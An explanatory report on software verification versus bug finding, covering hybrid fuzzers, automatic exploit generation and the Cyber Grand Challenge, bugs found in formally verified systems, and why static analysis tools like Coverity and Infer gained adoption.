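Most researchers blamed the slowness of symbolic execution on path explosion and hard solver queries. But hybrid fuzzers can still be very slow, even though they largely avoid path explosion by following only paths the fuzzer has already found. *QSYM* (Yun, Lee et al., 2018) traced much of the delay to the way symbolic execution engines run programs. KLEE and angr translate a program into a simpler language and interpret it step by step, instead of running its machine instructions directly. *QSYM* measured this as 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the program normally, not counting time in the solver.

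QSYM runs the program on the processor and interprets only the instructions that handle symbolic data. It skips blocks of code that it has already processed many times. It also does not require every answer to be exact. If the solver cannot satisfy a whole path condition, QSYM may solve only the condition at the last branch. The resulting input may not follow the predicted path, but the fuzzer can run it in milliseconds and discard it if it reaches nothing new. SAGE also tolerated wrong predictions, but QSYM accepts more of them in exchange for speed.

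Yun and colleagues report that QSYM did better than Driller on 104 of the same 126 contest programs. On LAVA-M, a set of Unix programs into which researchers had inserted bugs, QSYM found 14 times as many bugs as VUzzer, a fuzzer that uses program analysis but no solver. Inserted bugs like these often depend on a magic number in the input, which favors tools with a solver. More convincingly, QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight real programs that AFL and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already tested heavily, including the video software ffmpeg.

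*Symbolic execution with SymCC* (Poeplau and Francillon, 2020) removed the interpreter by using a C and C++ compiler to build the symbolic reasoning into the program. Where the source code adds two numbers, the compiled program adds them and, if either depends on the input, also records a formula for the sum. The processor runs all of this directly.

Poeplau and Francillon report that SymCC was on average 12 times faster than KLEE and about 10 times faster than QSYM. In some cases it was up to 1,000 times faster than KLEE. Used with a fuzzer on real software, it consistently covered more code and found two vulnerabilities in OpenJPEG, an image library that others had tested heavily. Its main practical drawback is that it needs the source code, while QSYM works on compiled programs. SymCC's formulas also omit the computation inside any library that was compiled without it.

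These results suggest that engineering explains much of fuzzing's lead. Researchers had built symbolic execution tools to be exact and general, and accepted that this made them extremely slow. Once a fuzzer could check the tools' answers, researchers could give up some exactness for a lot more speed.

Fuzzers were improving too, often by replacing a solver with methods that need less computation. AFL accepts a dictionary of keywords that a file format uses, and can identify some likely keywords by flipping bytes and checking which flips change the program's path. AFL++'s CMPLOG feature records the values a program compares. If the program compares four bytes of the input with 0x0123ABCD, AFL++ can copy that number into the file and try again. This handles many of the checks that stopped AFL in the Driller experiments, without building a formula, but it helps little when the program first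 transforms the input in a complicated way. For files protected by a checksum, Zalewski advised removing the check from the program before fuzzing it.

### Model checkers beat fuzzers on small C programs

Fuzzing did not win every comparison. In *Software Verification: Testing vs. Model Checking* (2017), Dirk Beyer and Thomas Lemberger used 5,693 C programs to compare six test generators, including AFL and KLEE, with four model checkers, including CBMC and two versions of ESBMC. To treat the test generators fairly, they wrote a framework that ran the generated tests and checked whether any triggered a failure. The model checkers found substantially more bugs in less time and needed fewer changes to the programs. KLEE found more bugs than any other test generator, including AFL.

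On these programs, tools designed for verification were also better than fuzzers at finding bugs. This contradicts the simple view that fuzzers are better at finding bugs and solvers are better at proofs.

The choice of programs probably explains much of the difference. They came from the collection used in the annual software verification competition, where the developers of these model checkers had competed and so had good reason to tune their tools to it. Most of the programs are small and self-contained, with a marked error location and no operating system or large libraries to model. A solver can often analyze the whole program. The failure may also depend on an exact combination of numbers, which is difficult for a fuzzer to find. AFL was designed for image libraries and file parsers, which are too large for most model checkers but can process a small file in under a millisecond.

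Beyer and Lemberger's result therefore conflicts less with Zalewski's estimate than it seems to. They counted how many known failures each tool could reach in a fixed set of programs, while Zalewski counted the vulnerabilities that people reported in widely used software. Fuzzing could reach fewer of the known failures and still find more of the reported vulnerabilities, because it needs little preparation and works on almost any program that can read a file.

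### What developers use now

*American fuzzy lop*, Zalewski's page for the fuzzer AFL, lists vulnerabilities that people found with it in well over 100 programs, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, OpenSSL and the iOS kernel. AFL is no longer under development, and the page now recommends AFL++.

The largest public fuzzing effort is OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016 to test important open-source software continuously. According to Google's project page, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Its main engines are coverage-guided fuzzers such as libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, none of which relies on symbolic execution. These totals show that fuzzing works at a very large scale, but they don't show that it finds more bugs than a hybrid fuzzer would with the same computing power, because nobody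 has run a hybrid fuzzer at that scale.

Hybrid tools have done well in competitions. FuSeBMC, which combines fuzzing with the bounded model checker ESBMC, won the overall category at Test-Comp 2022, an annual contest for tools that generate tests for C programs. The contest programs, like those in Beyer and Lemberger's study, suit a solver better than most production software does.

There is much less public evidence of hybrid fuzzers in routine use. Microsoft's years of running SAGE are still the best-documented case. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) treats combining symbolic execution with other methods as one of the main ways to make it practical, along with analyzing less of the program and guiding the search. But researchers have published many more hybrid tools than companies have reported using. AFL++ can optionally connect to SymCC, so developers can try the combination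 fairly easily. On the project page, SymCC's maintainers describe it as "currently understaffed" and say they hope to return to active development at some point.

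## Can solvers show that a bug is exploitable?

Fuzzers and symbolic execution tools can produce crashes faster than developers can fix them. In June 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a simple fuzzer on 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. In about 13 minutes, the fuzzer caused 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs, according to their article *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014). Some bugs can only make a program crash, while others let an attacker take control of it. Developers need to tell the two kinds apart, which security teams call triage.

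The type of crash gives a first indication of whether a bug is exploitable. In *Software Model Checking for Security*, Godefroid (2012) classed crashes from writing to a forbidden address as always exploitable, and crashes from reading one as sometimes exploitable. Dividing by zero is harder to exploit, but an attacker can still use it to shut down a service.

Triage often depends on details that the source code does not show. If a C program writes 12 bytes into an 11-byte array, it breaks the rules of the language. But most compilers add spare bytes after the array, so the mistake is unlikely to help an attacker.

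### Adding the attack to the formula

An exploit is an input that uses a bug to do something the attacker wants. Automatic exploit generation searches for exploits with a program. Symbolic execution already provides a path condition, which describes the inputs that reach the bug. The tool adds a second formula that describes a successful attack, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies both:

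bug(input) **and** exploit(input)

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) describes this as verifying that a program is exploitable, whereas ordinary verification tries to show that it is safe. The second formula is a specification, so someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. A software company might care mainly about attackers taking control, an intelligence agency might add leaks of secret data, and a safety board might add anything that stops a critical service. Most researchers have focused on control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

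With a solver, a tool can prove that a bug is exploitable, but it can rarely prove that a bug is harmless. If the solver finds an input, the tool can run the program on it and see whether the attack works. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input on the path it encodes meets its definition of an attack, but the bug might still be exploitable through another path or by another kind of attack.

### What AEG and Mayhem found

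The first tool, also called AEG, produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs. Two of the exploits used previously unreported vulnerabilities. AEG took just under two minutes per exploit on average, and 21 minutes for the slowest.

AEG was an extension of KLEE, but KLEE alone found only one of these exploitable bugs. Much of the improvement came from a quick preliminary analysis that ruled out inputs unlikely to lead to an exploit. For six of the 16 exploits, the researchers also had to supply part of the input, such as the "@" that a mail program expects in an address. They picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how often AEG would succeed on a program chosen at random.

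AEG needed the source code, while its successor, Mayhem, works on compiled programs. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reports exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows, including two for undocumented vulnerabilities. Generating an exploit took from 2 seconds to almost 4 hours.

For ten of the 29 programs, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash, which is the usual starting point in triage. They then tested six programs with less and less of the crashing input. In most of them, Mayhem went abruptly from succeeding to running out of time, sometimes after the researchers removed a single character. Mayhem was therefore much better at judging whether a known crash was exploitable than at finding these bugs itself.

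The 52 Debian bugs were a fairer test of triage, because the researchers had not selected them for being exploitable. They checked each one by hand and found that five allowed control-flow hijacking. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, each in under 30 seconds. On the fifth, the solver could not handle one constraint. That constraint was unnecessary, and without it Mayhem finished in less than five seconds. Mayhem had correctly identified four urgent bugs, but a developer who assumed the other 48 were not exploitable would have left one exploitable bug in place.

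The team later ran Mayhem on all of Debian. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports 13,875 new bugs in 37,391 programs and 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. Brumley, who co-founded the company that sells Mayhem, put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. Mayhem could exploit fewer than 2 percent of the bugs. If the true share of exploitable bugs were close to that, triage would be very valuable, but the share could be higher because Mayhem misses some exploitable bugs.

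An exploit also does not show that an attacker can reach the vulnerable program. One of the four Debian exploits was for a program that does not normally receive input from outsiders. The researchers argue that such results are still useful because another installation might expose the same program.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated attack and defense together in a public contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Without human intervention, each finalist's system had to find vulnerabilities in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in its opponents' copies and patch its own. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that the final ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours.

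The organizers made the programs easier to analyze than ordinary software. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the contest's operating system had only seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. This removed most of the work of modeling the environment. Each team also had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores.

A system could not win by attacking alone, because its patches also had to stop exploits without breaking the program or slowing it down much. The organizers gave each team's patches to its opponents, who could copy them or look for ways around them. In the qualifying round, one of the teams that crashed the most programs was eliminated because its patches performed badly.

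Mayhem won the $2 million first prize (DARPA, 2016), even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest (Zurier, 2016). Xandra came second, ranking first at preventing exploits but fourth at attacking (*Xandra*, 2018). Mechanical Phish, from a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third, although it exploited more programs than any other system, according to InfoconDB's *Keynote*.

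Almost every competitor used symbolic execution, usually as one method among several. Mechanical Phish combined AFL with angr, the pairing behind Driller, and then tried to turn each crash into an exploit. Mayhem found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic execution. Brumley says that symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program, where the fuzzer then found the bug. The solver therefore contributed to more than 33 percent of the bugs, but nobody measured how many of the fuzzer's bugs it would have found alone.

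To patch programs, the systems relied much less on finding a specific bug. Mayhem could add general protections to a whole program or insert a check where it had found a bug. Mechanical Phish also used both kinds of patch. In the qualifying round, it crashed 42 of roughly 130 programs but prevented crashes in 49.

Mayhem tested its patches by generating tests from the original program and replaying them on the patched one to look for lost features and slowdowns. This did not prove that the patched program still behaved like the original. The contest penalized slow programs, so leaving a known bug in place could be better than patching it. If a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, Mayhem might keep the vulnerable version unless it predicted an attack.

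Mayhem next played against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and came last with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. It also exploited a line of code that one team of experts had suspected but could not exploit, because the attack depended on an extremely complicated combination of branches. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

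### What the formula leaves out

*SMT Solvers for Software Security* (Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles, 2012) examines why solvers had found many real vulnerabilities but had produced exploits only under simplified conditions. It concludes that the solvers were good enough, but the formulas lacked information. To decide whether an addition can overflow, a solver needs the program's arithmetic and the conditions on its inputs, which are both in the path condition. An attack also depends on facts that the path condition leaves out.

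Whether a bug is exploitable can depend on the layout of memory. As programs run, they request and release blocks of memory from an area called the heap. What lies next to a vulnerable block depends on everything the program has requested so far, and therefore on earlier inputs. The systems that Vanegue and colleagues reviewed did not model how inputs affect this layout, so they could not handle many of the most common vulnerabilities in web browsers. As Heelan wrote when their survey came out, no amount of computing power or solver improvement can make up for information that is missing from the formula.

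Operating systems also defend against exploits by moving parts of a program to different places in memory (address space layout randomization) and by stopping the processor from running data as code (data execution prevention). AEG and Mayhem did not try to get past either defense. If the formula assumes a fixed layout but the real system randomizes it, the solver may return a spurious counterexample, an attack that works in the model but only crashes the real program.

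These defenses do not make a bug safe to ignore. The Carnegie Mellon team had shown in separate work that a program could often adapt a simple exploit to get past both defenses as Windows and Linux then implemented them. Vanegue and colleagues replied that such programs still worked only under restricted conditions, and that their models became much less accurate when the defenses worked as intended.

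Real attacks also tend to have several stages. An attacker might use one bug to learn where something is in memory and another to take control. In *PhD Thesis*, an undated account of later research, Heelan argues that every system known to him, up to and including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge, was flawed because it tried to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. Human experts usually treat the crash as a starting point and discard most of the original input.

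Heelan's own system, Gollum, divided exploit generation into stages and used methods from fuzzing to search for a solution to each. Heelan tested it on ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters. He left out solvers to see how far fuzzing could go, but expects them to keep a limited role in steps that need exact reasoning. Symbolic execution had thus lost ground to fuzzing in exploit generation for much the same reason as in bug finding.

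### One engine for attack and defense

Missing information limits defensive uses of solvers too. Vanegue and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a 2003 bug in the email program Sendmail. A loop copies an address into a fixed amount of memory and tracks a limit on how far it may write. The limit should fall by one when a bracket or parenthesis opens and rise by one when it closes. The programmers forgot to lower it for an opening parenthesis, so each pair of parentheses raised the limit by one, and enough pairs let the loop write past the end of that memory.

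A solver can prove the corrected loop safe if someone supplies the right inductive invariant. The invariant must state that the limit is 15 when nothing is open, 14 when either a bracket or a parenthesis is open, and 13 when both are. The proof fails with a slightly simpler invariant that also allows a limit of 14 when both are open, because closing the bracket would then raise the limit to 15 with the parenthesis still open. The real loop never reaches that state. Vanegue and colleagues knew of no public tool that could find the correct invariant automatically.

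The survey's other defensive example is analyzing malware, which is often scrambled to hide what it does. Analysts write tools to unscramble the code, and a solver can check whether the scrambled and unscrambled versions always produce the same result, much as chip makers check gates against RTL. This works well for code without branches. Such a check revealed possible translation errors in a commercial product that scrambles programs to protect them from copying. The survey also shows how solvers can be used against copy protection, by helping to break weak software licensing schemes.

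Exploit generation required little change to the underlying engine. AEG's developers added about 5,000 lines to KLEE and used the existing solver STP, while Mayhem used Z3. The main change was to the specification, which described a successful attack instead of a safe program.

*Automatic Exploit Generation* points out that better software verification is likely to mean better exploit generation. It presents the work as a way for defenders to prioritize bugs, but advises them to assume that attackers might have similar tools. A working exploit convinces a developer that a bug is urgent, but it is also what an attacker needs. After the Cyber Grand Challenge, Brumley set aside Mayhem's offensive capabilities and developed it as a commercial product for defense, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*.

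## Why do counterexamples pay off more reliably than proofs?

The main reason bug finding has been so reliably useful is probably that anyone who can replay a counterexample on the real system can check it without trusting the tool that found it. Some of the other reasons people give also apply to proofs.

### What a mistake in the tool costs

Each of SAGE's many wrong predictions wasted some solver time and a single test. A wrong prediction could also make SAGE miss a bug, but nobody was relying on SAGE to find every bug.

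A mistake in a proof tool is more dangerous because the tool's output can look just like success. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers in agreement. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and read its output. The verifier printed a count of errors and then, if its solver, Z3, had crashed, a second message reporting the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first message. IronFleet also came with a copy of Z3 packaged with incompatible libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever the verifier called it. The build tool therefore accepted every program as verified, even one that asserted "false".

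Something similar happened in mathematics in July 2026 because of one of that month's bugs in Lean's kernel. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. A security notice on Openwall (2026) describes a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that appeared online on July 25. Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted it, and it took three days for someone to trace it to the kernel bug. If the disproof had instead given a number whose sequence returned to its starting point without reaching 1, anyone could have checked it with a few lines of code, without relying on Lean.

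A program can be correct even if its proof is worthless. Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code fails only if it contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. None of the five bugs they found in specifications and verification tools made a server crash or give a wrong answer. A worthless proof does the most harm when someone has dropped other checks because of it, as Intel did for the Core i7's execution cluster.

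### Partial specifications and partial results

A search for bugs can start from a specification as weak as "do not crash", and sometimes from less. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the right number. This method is called differential testing, and KLEE's comparison of Coreutils with BusyBox was another example.

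The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 situations in which the compiler may choose among several behaviors. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines of code comes from avoiding these cases.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 bugs in their compiler the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Yang and colleagues argue that automated verification could not have found many of these errors, because nobody had written down precisely what the faulty parts should do.

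Differential testing would miss a mistake that every compiler shares, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Proofs can use partial specifications too, so needing only a partial specification is less of an advantage for counterexample search than it first seems. Equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit, much as Csmith's users compare compilers, and a team can prove that a program never reads outside its memory without specifying what the program is for.

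Bug searches and proofs differ more in the value of their partial results. A compiler bug found on the first day is worth fixing even if the search stops on the second. Half a proof saves little testing, as Intel's engineers found. But proof attempts often expose bugs, as in the sorting routine that Groce and colleagues checked, so an abandoned proof is rarely useless.

Counterexamples also tend to be short. Infineon's processor bugs needed at most 10 instructions to trigger. But Csmith found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, and a compiler developer can do little with a failing program that large until someone shortens it.

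### What a clean run of tests shows

The standard reply in favor of proof is Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Statistics can at least limit how common the remaining failures are. Suppose a program fails on a share p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent tests drawn at random from those uses. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent level, set this probability to 5 percent:

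1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

After 3,000 passing tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the program fails on at most one use in 1,000. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the tester needs three billion passing tests.

A tester running a billion tests per second would need about 48,000 years to rule out a failure as rare as Intel's FMUL bug in this way.

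The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the test oracle detects every failure. Fuzzers violate the first assumption by design, since they build each input from earlier ones and look for unusual behavior. The 105 million runs of lean-zip therefore do not show that it fails on fewer than one use in 35 million, even though the rule gives that figure.

A low failure rate is also much less reassuring if someone is trying to cause a failure. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, each equally likely to cause an accident, and its developers fix 90 of them. Accidents fall by 90 percent, but an attacker needs only one of the ten remaining bugs. Finding one by random search now takes ten times as long, but once the attacker has it, the attack can work every time on every computer that runs the program.

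### The price of the next bug

In real programs, some bugs are far easier to find than others. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how this affects the computing power needed to find more. They ran the fuzzers LibFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they assumed that doubling the machines would halve the time a campaign takes, and rescaled the recorded times.

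Adding machines made it easy to find the same bugs faster. On a set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

Suppose a program has ten bugs. A random test hits the most common one 1 time in 1,000, and each of the others half as often as the one before, so the tenth takes about 512,000 tests to find. If ordinary use resembles the tests, fixing the first nine bugs prevents 99.9 percent of accidents. An attacker could still look for the tenth bug, which is the hardest to find.

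This makes heavy fuzzing a better defense than the example with 100 equal bugs suggests. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines. It rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who then ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more.

The paper also estimates that an attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding a bug. That looks too low. Five bugs from a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, so the paper's own rule seems to allow a chance of around one in two.

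Godefroid (2011) makes a related argument for search in *Tests from Proofs*, claiming that a program is as good as verified for practical purposes if nobody can find bugs in it. Microsoft had issued fewer than five security bulletins for all the Windows 7 file parsers SAGE had tested, and Godefroid suspected that many attackers had moved on to easier targets.

Both arguments hold only if the attacker has no better method than the defender. Böhme and Falk's estimates are for a fixed fuzzer, and they agree with practitioners who told them that a smarter fuzzer can greatly reduce the computation needed to find a bug. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an AI model wrote new test programs for about a dozen entry points in zlib, a widely used compression library that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. The most successful program found bugs in valid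 internal states that arise only when the operating system cannot keep up with the data. The existing tests fed random inputs to the library's file functions and did not create those states.

An attacker with a new idea may therefore not need 100 times the defender's machines. A valid proof would still hold against the new method if the proof covered the code and conditions in question.

### Where the bugs in proved software are

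If proofs deliver what they promise, proved code should survive a search that breaks everything else. Yang and colleagues tested this with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved most of the translation from C to processor instructions correct. They did find bugs. CompCert mistranslated this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. The version CompCert compiled returned 0, because CompCert did not compare the values as signed numbers. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part of the compiler that first processes the source code, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit, but the assembler, a separate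 program that CompCert relies on, caught the error.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. CompCert was also the only one in which the team found no bugs in the middle stages, which optimize the program. This is strong evidence for the proof, though only for the kinds of program Csmith could generate, which had no strings or floating-point numbers.

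Fonseca and colleagues looked for the same pattern in distributed systems, where several servers must stay consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. They spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read would return a whole request, and failed when only part had arrived |
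| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted every program |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code were serious, and nine could make a server crash or hang. To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require this filtering.

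For comparison, the researchers examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, it is impressive that they found no protocol bugs in the prototypes, since they searched for them specifically. The two bugs in lean-zip were also outside the proved code.

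These studies suggest that proofs and searches work well together. Testers can use a proof to see which code they can mostly leave alone and which assumptions they need to check. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specification, the tools and the connecting code, which often came to a few hundred lines. Those tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proving a parser safe with a bug finder

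In a 2011 talk, Godefroid asked how Microsoft could know "when to stop fuzzing". One answer was to let SAGE run until it had covered every path. Christakis and Godefroid tried this in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser* (2015), on the animated-cursor code that had needed an emergency patch in 2007.

They first had to remove the shortcuts that made SAGE fast. Every prediction had to be correct, no solver query could time out, and SAGE could no longer skip constraints to save time. They then worked through the 47 functions at the core of the parser:

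1. They ran SAGE on each function separately, for up to 12 hours. This covered every path through 34 of them, with one helper function checked only as part of its caller.
2. Many of the others had loops whose length depended on the file. The researchers fixed the number of repetitions by hand, which settled one more function.
3. For the remaining 12, they relied on stored summaries of five functions.

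The work took three months, which is a short time for a proof about real software. Christakis and Godefroid contrast it with the verification of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one computer. That verification took more than ten people several years, but they were proving much more about a much more complicated program.

The parser's proof covered only files of up to 110 bytes with one image per icon, while the cursor files in SAGE's earlier tests averaged 5,400 bytes. Raising the limit from 100 bytes to 110 increased the running time from 67 minutes to more than seven hours, so covering ordinary files this way was impractical. The proof also covered only memory errors that an attacker could control through the file, and it depended on SAGE itself being correct.

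It also applied to a repaired version of the parser, because the original was not safe. The parser set aside memory for an icon according to the image sizes declared in the file, and if those sizes were too small, it later read past the end of that memory. Microsoft fixed these bugs, which the researchers believed would be hard to exploit. Microsoft had fuzzed the parser for years with SAGE and other tools.

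Christakis and Godefroid concluded only that further security-critical overflows were unlikely. Their proof would not have made it safe for Microsoft to stop fuzzing larger cursor files. But the proof attempt found real bugs in code that had already been tested for years.

### When search is the better investment

Search works best when a failure is easy to replay. A tester can run a suspicious image through a parser in milliseconds and discard it if nothing happens. A failure in a distributed system may require a particular packet to arrive twice while another server restarts, so Fonseca and colleagues had to build a tool that interferes with the network and disk. If nobody can safely replay a failure, we can't trust the counterexample any more than we trust the model that produced it.

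Search also needs a clear test oracle, such as a crash or a disagreement between compilers. Without one, people must judge each result by hand, and a fuzzer can produce far more results than they can judge.

Counterexamples are more useful when developers can repair failures one at a time. LLVM's developers fixed the bugs that Csmith found, often within hours. These fixes also made rarer bugs easier to find, because common failures had been hiding them. Repairs work less well when many failures share a cause, as Microsoft learned when its first patch for animated cursors was too narrow.

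Finally, the failures that remain must be tolerable. A rare crash in a photo viewer is a nuisance that the developers can fix in the next update. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in a program that attackers target or a product that its maker cannot update.

A proof needs a clear specification even more than a search does, so a clear oracle does not favor search over proof. Arithmetic circuits have a clear specification, and their failures are easy to replay in simulation. Intel still had a good reason to pay for proofs, because a wrong multiplication in a finished chip can be very expensive to repair and customers may not tolerate it.

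## Why do visible bugs win adoption over invisible assurance?

Copty and colleagues began their 2001 comparison of SAT and BDD tools by explaining that Intel now measured formal verification's contribution to a correct design "in comparison to the contribution of other validation methods", meaning simulation. Intel's engineers had previously judged formal verification by whether it could prove interesting things about a design.

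That is a reasonable test, but it is hard to apply to a proof. A bug has a date, a report and an engineer who must fix it, so a manager can count the bugs two tools find and compare the totals, but nobody can count failures that never happened. If a chip works, nobody can tell whether it would also have worked without the proofs. The case for the Pentium 4's proofs relied on a judgment that other checks would have missed about 20 of the bugs they found. Intel was willing to pay on that basis after the FDIV recall, but most companies have not had a comparable loss.

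### How SAGE won its users

Microsoft required its product teams to fuzz any code that handled untrusted input, but it did not require them to use SAGE. The Windows and Office divisions had their own fuzzing labs, which SAGE's developers did not control. Bounimova and colleagues say they had to earn the divisions' trust over several years by repeatedly finding security bugs that competing fuzzers had missed.

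The fuzzing requirement made this easier. The labs already had machines for fuzzing, and SAGE, like any other fuzzer, produced files that crashed programs. Missing a bug was also clearly expensive, because fixing a flaw in one Windows file parser could mean patching more than a billion PCs, which Bounimova and colleagues expected to cost millions of dollars.

The team also worked to make the results easy to see. Every SAGE run had its own web page showing the number of crashes, and the developers could email the link to the people running the tool. The team regularly updated the programs under test, so that a reported bug would probably still be there when a developer tried to reproduce it. The unsatisfiable queries that made up most of the solver's work gave a product team nothing to fix.

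### What Coverity's customers did with bug reports

Static analysis tools look for errors in a program's code without running it. Coverity began selling one in 2002, and by December 2009 it had about 700 customers. The company deliberately made its tool unsound, aiming only to find as many bugs as possible. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how the company sold it.

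A salesperson and an engineer visited the customer, ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code, and usually presented the bugs the same day. A team offering a proof would have had little to show that day. Customers who had just suffered from a particular bug were the easiest to convince if the tool found it, but if the tool missed it, finding hundreds of other bugs made little difference.

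Even so, many customers did not care about the bugs they saw. When shown a serious memory error, some replied that the program would crash and they would get a call. Others did not believe the report. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array.

False alarms made this worse. Bessey and colleagues found that when more than about 30 percent of reports were false, people began to ignore the tool. They then dismissed complicated but real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most. Coverity aimed for a false alarm rate below 20 percent in its established checks, and usually chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs.

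A bug also counted only if the customer understood it. For years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of several threads, because those errors were harder to explain than to find. But it could use much more sophisticated analysis to remove false alarms, because customers didn't have to understand why a report had been removed.

Managers also disliked new bugs because they wanted to see the bug count fall. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors. Some customers therefore never upgraded just before a release, when finding more bugs would have been most useful.

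Errors that Coverity's tool missed caused much less trouble than false alarms did, because customers rarely knew what it had missed. Coverity's own developers could overlook these errors too. A mistake in their early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months, whereas one that produced hundreds of false alarms would have been obvious on the first day.

Coverity's experience suggests that making a bug visible is not enough to get it fixed. People fixed bugs that they understood, believed were real and felt responsible for. This evidence comes from one company with a product to sell, and its tool mostly did not depend on solvers.

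### Infer moved from the nightly list to code review

Facebook's static analyzer, Infer, came from research on proving programs correct. It uses separation logic, which lets a tool reason about only the memory that a piece of code uses. Facebook acquired the startup behind it, Monoidics, in 2013.

At first, Infer analyzed Facebook's whole Android app every night. Its developers checked the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers they thought best able to fix them. They believed fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false, but the programmers fixed almost none of the assigned issues. The team then made Infer comment on each change to the code while other programmers were reviewing it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the fix rate rose to over 70 percent, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same. When Facebook released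 Infer's source code in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80 percent.

Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. A report from the nightly run interrupted their other work, while a comment during review came when they were already thinking about the code. A comment on a new change also nearly always reached someone responsible for that change, while the author of an old bug might have left the company.

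This was not a controlled experiment, and the first group of reports was small. The nightly list also contained old bugs in code that seemed to work, while the comments were mostly about bugs a programmer was about to add, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people went from ignoring almost all of the tool's reports to acting on most of them, even though its reasoning had not improved.

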